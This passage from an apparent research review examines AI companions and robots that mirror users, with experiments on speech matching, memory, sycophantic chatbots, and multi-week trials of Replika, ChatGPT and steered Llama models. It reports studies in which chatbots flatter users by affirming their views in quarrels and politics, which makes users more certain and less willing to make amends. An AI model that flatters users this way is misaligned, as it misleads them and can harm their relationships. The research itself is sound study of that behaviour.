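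Children whose speech Tega matched showed more joy and laughter, and less fear and disappointment. But they also paid less attention and recognised slightly fewer of the new words afterwards, though most children scored near the top of that test. Children who got both the matching and the backstory used more of the new words in their own retellings than any other group. Matching alone didn't have this effect, and it didn't significantly change how willing children were to do Tega a favour, such as giving it a sticker. So the children enjoyed a robot that matched them, but there is much less evidence that they formed a closer bond with it.

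Rapport and other benefits did not always go together in work with older students either. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal report that Nichola Lubold and colleagues built robots that matched a student's pitch. Both undergraduates and middle school students learned more mathematics from these robots but did not report more rapport. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal add that Lubold's comparison robots had flatter voices. The students may have learned more because a lively voice held their attention, whether or not it resembled their own. Tega's voice was equally expressive in both conditions, so that experiment better isolates the effect of matching.

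Robots can also reuse a person's words. In *Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot*, Asano, Litman and colleagues (2022) analysed conversations in which 38 undergraduates taught ratio problems to a robot named Emma over Zoom, alone or in pairs. They identified the expressions that the student and Emma both used, and who said each one first. Students reported more rapport the more often Emma reused expressions they had introduced (r = 0.34), and less the more often they reused hers (r = −0.33). Rapport correlated most strongly with imbalance, and was lower the more one side supplied the shared vocabulary (r = −0.57).

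These are correlations, and Emma could not deliberately copy anyone. She gave prewritten replies that sometimes happened to contain the student's words. Asano and colleagues suggest that students felt understood when this happened and borrowed Emma's words when she seemed stuck. Smooth conversations could therefore have produced both the overlap and the rapport. The analysis also counted very common words like "the" as shared expressions, so it doesn't purely measure whether one speaker adopted the other's vocabulary.

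### Robots that remember their users

Robots that run on language models can repeat facts about a user as well as copy the user's manner of speaking. *M2HRI* (2026) found that adding long-term memory to such robots improved their recall and their awareness of users' preferences and, to a lesser extent, made the interaction more natural. Without long-term memory, the robots could follow the current conversation but came across as impersonal.

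A second experiment measured people's impressions in more detail. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) asked 43 people, mostly students, for their names and a few preferences, such as their comfort food and dream destination. A week later, each person watched two videos of Kim, a humanoid robot head, answering the same six prompts. In one video, Kim suggested ordering pizza. In the other, it suggested the comfort food the viewer had named, such as ramen, and mentioned having heard about it before.

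On a scale from 1 to 7, remembering raised Kim's ratings for warmth from 3.07 to 3.91 and for trustworthiness from 3.21 to 4.09. Ratings of how disturbing people found Kim stayed at about 4.2. Of the 43 viewers, 27 preferred the version with memory, but that split could be due to chance. Aschenbrenner and colleagues point out that any system that inserted personal details might have had the same effect. The viewers never spoke to Kim, and a robot that recalled something embarrassing in a live conversation might get a different reaction.

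Trustworthiness rose even though remembering that someone likes ramen is no evidence of being reliable about anything else. Yirmiya and Fonagy warned about this kind of effect, in which people become more receptive to a machine that seems to know them. The experiment didn't test whether viewers would have believed more of what Kim told them.

Kim's memory system also shows how a companion could come to mirror some parts of a person's life more than others. It ranks memories by

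score = 50 × similarity to the current conversation + strength

A memory's strength fades over days, grows each time the robot retrieves it, and is up to 71% higher if the person seemed highly emotional. If two memories are equally relevant, old and often used, the robot therefore retrieves the more emotional one first, which strengthens it further. For example, if a user once raged about his sister and once mentioned in passing that she had phoned on his birthday, the robot would tend to recall the rage when her name came up again. The experiment couldn't reveal this tendency because the researchers had filled Kim's memory with preferences in advance.

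### Robots that mirror beliefs

There is very little evidence on robots that adapt to a user's opinions. Kim remembered what people liked but not what they believed, and Tega and Emma never took sides on anything that mattered to the user. Even experiments with "agreeable" robots can be about politeness, which a robot can show whether or not it agrees with the user's opinions. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) compared an agreeable personality with a non-agreeable one, and checked the difference with dialogues from a word-guessing game. The agreeable version asked polite questions, while the other made snarky comments and seemed bored.

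A useful experiment would keep the robot's voice, manners and memory the same, and vary only whether it endorsed the user's opinion, questioned it or stayed neutral. Presenting the same replies as text on a screen could also test whether a physical body makes agreement more persuasive. The experiments on copying can't show how agreement affects a user's beliefs, because a person may come to like a robot that smiles back and still not adopt any new belief.

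## Single-conversation experiments on chatbots that affirm a user's views

Researchers test whether agreement changes what people think by randomly assigning volunteers to a chatbot that takes their side or one that doesn't, and then questioning them. Random assignment matters because people who seek out flattery may already differ from everyone else. The most widely reported of these experiments deal with quarrels like the one over the unanswered text. They appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026.

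### How much more often models affirm their users

Before the experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three kinds of material. For advice requests and statements of harmful conduct, GPT-4o labelled each reply according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned, explicitly declined to, or took no clear stance. The endorsement rate is

endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

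For the Reddit quarrels, the models simply had to say whether the poster was in the wrong.

| Material | Models' average endorsement rate | People's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit quarrels in which voters blamed the poster | 51% | 0%, because of how the posts were selected |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct | 47% | No comparison |

The article's summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and press accounts differ on what this means. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats the figure as a ratio, describing a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm someone's view. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the phrase but gives the gaps between individual models and people in percentage points.

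The figure of 49 is in percentage points. On the advice requests, Cheng and colleagues' preprint gives endorsement rates of 77% to 94% for the models and 39% for people, an average gap of 48 points. On average, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. No ratio can be calculated for the Reddit quarrels because the human rate is zero. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 has no human rate to compare it with.

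The endorsement rate also excludes replies without a clear stance, which made up most of the replies. Across all replies to the advice requests, people explicitly endorsed the user in 12%, and individual models did so in 11% to 40%. The difference in disapproval is more consistent, since people explicitly disapproved in 19% of their replies and no model did so in more than about 7%.

The human baseline came mostly from strangers on Reddit, along with some professional advice columnists. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a reader's letter in Science, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose third parties with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect AI to be neutral. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

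### Imagined and real quarrels

In two of the three experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves as the poster in a quarrel described on Reddit. In one quarrel, a man tells his family at his brother's house that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. In every case, GPT-4o had excused a poster whom Reddit users had blamed. Participants read either GPT-4o's original reply or a version rewritten to agree with the Reddit users.

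The third experiment used participants' own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues recruited 800 people who had been through something very similar to one of four awkward situations, such as leaving a sibling off a party guest list. Each participant discussed their case with GPT-4o for eight turns. Half got a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half got one instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathetic.

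Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing something about themselves.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right, affirming minus disapproving | Willingness to repair, affirming minus disapproving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
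| Imagined quarrel, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, which is unsurprising, since they may have decades of other evidence about a relative but only a paragraph about an imaginary quarrel. Still, a full point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one short conversation about a real event.

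The comparison chatbot was critical, so the one-point gap could mean that the affirming chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, one told neither to agree nor to disagree, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. There is some evidence that the critical chatbot accounts for part of the gap. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that, among 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming chatbot did not lead to more blame of the other party than one with a neutral chatbot.

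The researchers also chose live situations in which a reasonable person could side with either party, so nobody knows which participants were in the wrong. This makes it hard to call the live result a distortion of judgment. If the critical chatbot talked a blameless person into apologising, this would count as greater willingness to repair. The imagined quarrels have less of this problem, since there was at least a public verdict against the poster. Together, the experiments are convincing evidence that people move towards a chatbot's verdict, but weaker evidence that they would have judged better without the chatbot.

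The ratings also measure intentions, which people reported within minutes of the conversation. The live participants were paid volunteers in the US whom a survey had asked to recall a fairly minor past quarrel. Someone in the middle of a quarrel might be swayed more, or might forget the chatbot's opinion as soon as the other person calls. The closest measure of behaviour comes from the imagined quarrels, where participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. But the instructions told them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the message was partly another measure of whether they thought they were right, and it was never going to be sent.

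Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the live conversations and found that the affirming chatbot invited users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical chatbot did. This is a plausible reason for the drop in willingness to repair, though the experiment didn't test it separately. An affirming reply can still bring in the other person. For example, a chatbot could tell the man that his hurt makes sense and also ask what his sister's day had been like.

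People modestly preferred the affirming chatbot. In the live experiment, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its moral character 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The word "dependence" in the paper's title is based on that last rating. Wanting to return to a chatbot after one pleasant conversation isn't the same as depending on it, and testing whether one leads to the other would require studying repeated use.

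Participants didn't seem to notice that the affirming chatbot was one-sided. In written comments, 7% of its users described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of the critical chatbot's users. In the experiment that varied the stated author of the reply, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The direction of cause is uncertain because participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, and people probably see a verdict as fairer once they have accepted it.

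### Political opinions and self-image

Quarrels and political disputes rarely have an agreed answer, but a chatbot can bring far more outside information to a political dispute. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on how a chatbot's agreement affects political attitudes. Attitude extremity is the distance between someone's answer and the middle of the scale. It can rise while average opinion stays the same, as certainty does in Batista and Griffiths' model.

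*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, another with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

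Participants reported their attitude and their certainty before and after the conversation. These measurements, with the pet conversation as a reference point, make it possible to separate the effect of an agreeing chatbot from that of a disagreeing one, which Cheng and colleagues' design can't do. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot became more extreme and more certain, and people who talked to the disagreeing one became less extreme and less certain.

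The agreeing chatbot also made people more inclined to say that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Since the conversation was about politics and not about them, this suggests that people take agreement with their politics partly as a compliment.

Participants saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. They also enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and tended to choose it when they could. This is a serious obstacle to users correcting for sycophancy on their own. The warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model discounts flattering replies because she suspects the chatbot of flattery, but most of these participants seem to have been suspicious of the chatbot that disagreed with them.

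The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the agreeing chatbots offered facts that supported the user's position, and others only validated the user. The disagreeing chatbots differed in the same way. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain users' views were, and validation accounted for users' enjoyment.

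So the part of the reply that people liked was mostly not the part that changed their minds. A companion that says "I can see how much thought you've given this" may please users without changing their political views much, while a dry list of well-chosen statistics may change them considerably. The list resembles the replies of Chandra and colleagues' chatbot, which said only true things but misled its user by leaving others out. It is less clear whether this distinction applies to private quarrels. A chatbot has no statistics about a user's sister, so its verdict on the quarrel is itself the new information. Cheng and colleagues used replies that combined a verdict with reasons for it, so their results can't show which of the two had the effect.

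### Friendliness and agreement together

Companions are usually both friendly and agreeable, and the effect of agreement can depend on how friendly the chatbot is. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang tested this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They randomly assigned 224 people to a chatbot that was either friendly or less friendly, and that either adapted its answers to the user's opinion or didn't. Adapting to the user's opinion made the less friendly chatbot seem more authentic and increased people's trust in it, but it made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic and reduced their trust.

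This makes sense as a judgment about motives. A brusque person has shown no wish to please, so their agreement is probably sincere, while someone who is charming to everybody could be agreeing just to please.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment provides a way to check this, because half the participants received replies in a warm, chatty style and half in a machine-like one. The effect of affirmation for each style can be calculated from the preprint's regression results.

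| Rating | Effect of affirmation, machine-like style | Effect of affirmation, warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in its moral character | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Wish to use it again | +0.83 | +0.26 |

When the chatbot had a warm style, affirming users' views did not increase their moral trust in it. The other ratings of the chatbot showed a similar pattern, but only the difference in moral trust remained significant after Cheng and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. This partly fits the finding of Sun and Wang, in whose experiment agreement from a friendly chatbot reduced trust rather than just failing to raise it.

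The warm critic in this experiment opened one reply with "I think it's important to be honest with you, as a friend would." People gave it about as much moral trust as they gave the warm flatterer. A companion may therefore lose less by disagreeing than the average results suggest, if it disagrees kindly. However, the first two rows of the table show that warmth removed much of the reward for flattery but none of its influence, so people who didn't especially trust the flatterer still adopted its verdict.

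### Feeling heard by a machine

The case for rapport rests on a different kind of reply, one that recognises what a person feels. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested such replies in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (PNAS, 2024). Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person. The researchers varied the stated source independently of the real one, so some participants were told that a human had written Bing Chat's reply, and others that an AI had written a person's.

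The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, and the AI was better at identifying their emotions. Outside raters found that the AI kept to emotional support, while the human writers were more likely to offer practical suggestions. An AI can do all this without agreeing with the person, just as Rogers thought a therapist could accept a client without agreeing with them.

People felt less heard when a label led them to believe that a reply came from an AI, whether or not it did. Reis's account of closeness predicts this effect.

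Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people value a reply less when it is labeled as AI-written. For *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people. An AI wrote every reply, but some were labeled as human. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which make the least sense coming from a program. Participants who suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI also felt less supported.

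Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, also in 2025, found that participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including replies from trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. This is compatible with the finding by Rubin and colleagues, who kept the words the same and changed only the label. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different words, and better wording can raise ratings by more than an AI label lowers them. Participants in the Ovsyannikova study were also judging replies to other people's troubles, and being told that a machine wrote the reply probably matters more to the person who was hoping that somebody cared.

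Cheng and colleagues' second experiment tested whether labeling a reply as AI-written also protects people from bad advice, a question that research on feeling heard had left open. Participants read identical replies to the imagined quarrels and were told that either a person or an AI had written them. The human label raised ratings of the reply's quality by 0.64 points and trust in the writer's moral character by 1.09. It did not significantly change how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Telling users that they are talking to a machine thus seems to reduce their comfort somewhat without making the advice less influential.

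That result also counts somewhat against Yirmiya and Fonagy's suggestion that rapport makes users receptive to a chatbot's errors. If it did, people who trusted the adviser less should have been harder to sway. This isn't a full test, because the participants were imagining somebody else's quarrel and had no history with the adviser. People who use a companion also know from the start that it is a machine, and they return to it anyway. A label that lowers ratings in a ten-minute survey may have little effect after a hundred conversations, or it may matter more when the user badly wants someone to care.

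## Trials in which people used a chatbot for weeks

Someone who hears a compliment from a chatbot every day may stop noticing it, or may come to expect the same from friends. Researchers have to follow people through repeated conversations to find out which. Several teams did this in trials of two to six weeks, randomly assigning people to different chatbots or to some other activity. Only one team varied whether the chatbot affirmed its users. The others varied how friendly it was, what people discussed with it, or whether people had a chatbot at all, so their trials provide only indirect evidence about mirroring.

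### Why a neutral chatbot matters

The trial that varied affirmation is part of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the 2026 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues that also contains the experiment on blame. They compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. The neutral chatbot is the important addition, because the gap between an affirming and a challenging chatbot has two parts:

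affirming − challenging = (affirming − neutral) + (neutral − challenging)

As an invented example, suppose people's average willingness to apologise is 4.0 out of 7 after talking to an affirming chatbot, 4.1 after a neutral one and 4.9 after a challenging one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, affirmation lowered willingness by only 0.1 points, while challenge raised it by 0.8. An experimenter who tested only the affirming and challenging chatbots would find a gap of 0.9 points and might wrongly attribute all of it to flattery. In this example, a company would increase users' willingness to apologise far more by adding some challenge than by only removing the flattery.

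Language models tend to affirm users even when they aren't told to, so an ordinary chatbot can't serve as the neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reply with no instructions about which side to take, then used a second request to remove any validating or affirming language. For the challenging chatbot, they started the conversation with a hidden exchange in which the user seemed to ask for flaws and contradictions in their own reasoning.

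Removing validating language may also have removed some emotional mirroring. For example, "That sounds really painful" validates a feeling without endorsing anything the user did, so deleting it would make the chatbot colder as well as more neutral. Some of the difference between the affirming and neutral chatbots could therefore come from the affirming one recognising users' feelings, as Rogers recommended, rather than from flattery.

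### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues first ran three short studies. In one, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with a chatbot. They associated emotional support and esteem support (help with feeling good about oneself) mainly with friends and family. In the next study, 391 people discussed a problem with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, and the affirming one gave them more of both kinds of support. In the third, 592 people named the person they would normally ask for advice before talking to one of the chatbots. Those who got the affirming chatbot expected that it would take more effort to make that person understand them.

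The main trial tested whether such effects build up. It involved 1,364 US adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. All the topics concerned actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose them because uncritical support for such actions could do some damage. The effects could be smaller in everyday conversations, where a chatbot often has nothing to disagree with.

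Affirmation narrowed the gap between feeling understood by AI and feeling understood by people from 0.56 points to 0.13. People also became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the affirming chatbot as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their contact with other people slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the comparison group. Affirmation did not change the time they spent with others, their intellectual humility or their mood.

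Over the three weeks, people saw their friends as much as before but enjoyed it a little less. This fits Turkle's prediction that people who get used to undemanding machines will find friends harder work, but it doesn't fit the displacement hypothesis. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the drop in satisfaction depended on how closely the AI matched the people in participants' lives, not on how the AI seemed to them on its own. That explanation is less certain than the drop itself because it relies on participants' ratings of both the AI and the people. People already disappointed in their friends may have rated the chatbot closer to them for that reason.

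A difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it matters mainly because so many people use chatbots. The trial compared social satisfaction only between chatbots, so it can't show whether the affirming chatbot left people less satisfied than having no chatbot would have. The group without AI took only the first and last surveys, and the questions about social satisfaction were in the surveys chatbot users took in between.

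People with weaker social networks did not react more strongly than others, and neither did people with more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This counts against the expectation, drawn from theories of childhood mirroring, that constant agreement most affects people with few other relationships. But the sample represented the general population, so it probably included few severely isolated people.

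### Blame and perspective-taking

In the additional experiment with 1,099 people, users of the affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral chatbot did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' finding that an affirming chatbot left people less willing to make amends than a critical one did.

One explanation is that the critical chatbot produced most of that gap, as in the invented example above. Another is that the experiments asked different questions. For example, a man can become more confident that he was right to complain about his sister without blaming her more for the quarrel.

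It is also possible that participants took the neutral chatbot's replies as approval, the worry that led Cheng and colleagues to leave out a neutral condition. Both chatbots could then have made participants more confident, and the comparison would show no difference. To test this, researchers could measure blame before and after the conversation or add a group that talks about something unrelated, as Rathje and colleagues did for political opinions.

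In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the affirming chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice. The advice was therefore worse, even though a single conversation didn't measurably increase how much people blamed others. Whether people blame others more after following such advice for months is unknown.

### Which chatbot people choose

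The fifth study tested whether people would avoid an affirming chatbot if they could compare it with the alternatives. After a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, 500 people picked the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but less likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many people seem to have picked the affirming chatbot for how the conversation felt. In the single-conversation experiments, by contrast, people tended to see an agreeing chatbot as unbiased. Those participants usually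 met only one chatbot, and comparing several may make flattery easier to notice. Noticing the flattery did not stop most people from choosing the affirming chatbot, although three turns with each chatbot is a very short trial.

### How the dose of friendliness matters

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with five degrees of what it calls relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, talks about itself and shows interest in a continuing relationship, but it doesn't have to agree with the user.

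To control the dose, they found a direction *v* in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to this behaviour. They then shifted the model's activity *h* along it:

new activity = h + λv

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0. Positive values make it more relationship-seeking, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The five versions range from −1 to +1. This method gives finer control than instructing the model to be friendly, and participants can't easily override it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

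For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal and emotional matters and the rest discussed British politics. Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions made people feel more understood (by 10.3 points) and sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points). As the weeks passed, people felt sadder at parting and less understood, and the feeling of being understood declined faster with the relationship-seeking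 versions.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which psychologists also see in addiction. Among their participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

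The measure of wanting was sadness at the end of conversations, and most of its increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People can feel sad about a goodbye without being dependent, and these participants were not addicted in any clinical sense. Still, those who had used a relationship-seeking version were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, while a single conversation a month earlier had no such effect.

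Engagement and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like one set to about λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level at which people became most attached.

Four weeks of relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connections). People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people in a separate study who had only one conversation with the AI all month, which suggests that the emotional conversations neither helped nor directly harmed them. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the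 two studies.

People clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had almost no effect on how much they liked it or how attached they became. Even without memory, friendlier versions of the chatbot seemed more personalised to people. In this trial, a warm manner did more than memory to make the chatbot feel close, though companion companies often advertise memory for that purpose.

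### Replika and word games

To learn what using a chatbot does, researchers need to compare its users with people who do something else, not with users of another chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They analysed the 155 who finished.

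The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The result makes large effects unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a drop in satisfaction like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

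One difference was that Replika users reported a greater desire to connect with others after one and two weeks (1.95 versus 1.46 out of 5 after the first week), though this difference had disappeared by day 21. The result could support the hypothesis that chatbots stimulate human contact. But the scale measured how much people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support and company "right now", so a high score could mean either that Replika had made them more interested in company or that it had left them feeling the lack of it.

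Guingrich and Graziano thought the effects might depend on whether people saw the chatbot as human. People who wanted more connection on the first day attributed more feelings, consciousness and human likeness to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness didn't predict this. People who saw Replika as more human also said it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52), and mostly described the effect as positive.

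Seeing the chatbot as human accounted statistically for a little over half of the link between wanting connection and reporting a social effect. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chatbots may therefore influence relationships through this perception. But nobody assigned people to see Replika as human, and someone who enjoys using it may give favorable answers about both its human qualities and its social effects. People who attributed human qualities to the word games also tended to say that the games had affected their social lives, so some of the correlation may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Seeing Replika as human made no difference on the separate scale of social health.

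Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Most people given a companion for three weeks evidently did not get hooked on it.

### A supportive chatbot and a random student

Comparing a chatbot with another person is a tougher test than comparing it with word games. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) made this comparison with 296 students in their first semester of university. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. The researchers had designed Sam as an ideal supportive friend who would listen, validate feelings and check in, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

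404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among both those who used the chatbot Sam and those who wrote in a diary. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, but this did not make them less lonely than the diary writers.

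Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so the students' loneliness can't have depended only on how much empathy they received. The students gave less empathy to Sam than to each other, and Li suspects that caring for someone else is part of what makes people feel less lonely. If so, a plausible criticism of mirroring companions is that they return the user's feelings but have no troubles of their own for the user to attend to. The trial didn't test this directly, but another could by having Sam ask for advice about its own problems.

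The human partners also had other advantages. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that the paired students met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a campus event. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details when the study ended. Most students weren't very lonely at the start and were surrounded by potential friends, so the trial doesn't show what a chatbot would do for a housebound person who realistically has no one to talk to instead.

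A chatbot that encourages people to connect with each other may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Over six weeks, loneliness fell slightly faster among students given the app than among those on a waiting list, and the app users' sense of belonging grew. Their depression and anxiety did not change. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the benefit could come from expecting the app to help. This matters because loneliness fell as much among Li's diary writers as among Sam's users.

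### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

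Participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Either change could be due to holidays or the season. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start of the study. Participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative with the chatbot.

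Fang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of use, people who typed to ChatGPT became more dependent on it than people who spoke to it. In text conversations, ChatGPT and its users disclosed about equal amounts about themselves, whereas in voice conversations the users disclosed less. The researchers call the match "conversational mirroring" and suggest that it may have made typists more dependent. But the averages could be similar without ChatGPT following its users. ChatGPT also gave more empathetic replies in text than in either of its two voices, so mirroring is only one of several differences that could explain the result.

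In the same data, people who thought ChatGPT recognised and cared about their feelings socialised more with other people at the end of the month, while those who thought it shared their feelings were more dependent on it. This is roughly what we would expect from Gergely and Watson's theory, because a chatbot that seems to share a user's distress has not marked the feeling as the user's own. These correlations are weak, and the researchers treat them as ideas for later experiments.

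*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses this trial, using the same 981 participants, so it isn't an independent replication. It covers whom participants would like to talk to about personal issues. They could choose AI, a human or both. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

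The shift depended on the topics that the researchers had assigned.

| Assigned topics | Chose AI, start to end | Chose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The lack of a group without a chatbot matters less here, because people who discussed non-personal topics provide a comparison. Having personal conversations, rather than simply using ChatGPT, made people more willing to have further personal conversations with AI. These are stated preferences, and nobody recorded whom participants went to the next time they were upset.

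The more often ChatGPT validated a person's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with roughly double the odds. This doesn't establish that validation draws people away from their friends, because 12 of the 13 conversational behaviours that Shi and colleagues examined predicted the same choice, including how often users shared their problems. People who confide in a chatbot receive more validation because they give it more to validate. Only a trial that varied validation while keeping the topics constant could separate the effect of validation from that of confiding.

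### The trials compared

The papers by Shi et al. and Fang et al. share a row in this table because they describe the same trial.

| Trial | Length and dose | What the researchers varied | Did they vary mirroring? | Main social and emotional outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 adults | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Affirming, neutral, challenging or no AI | Yes (affirmation) | Slightly less satisfaction with human contact, no change in mood or time with others |
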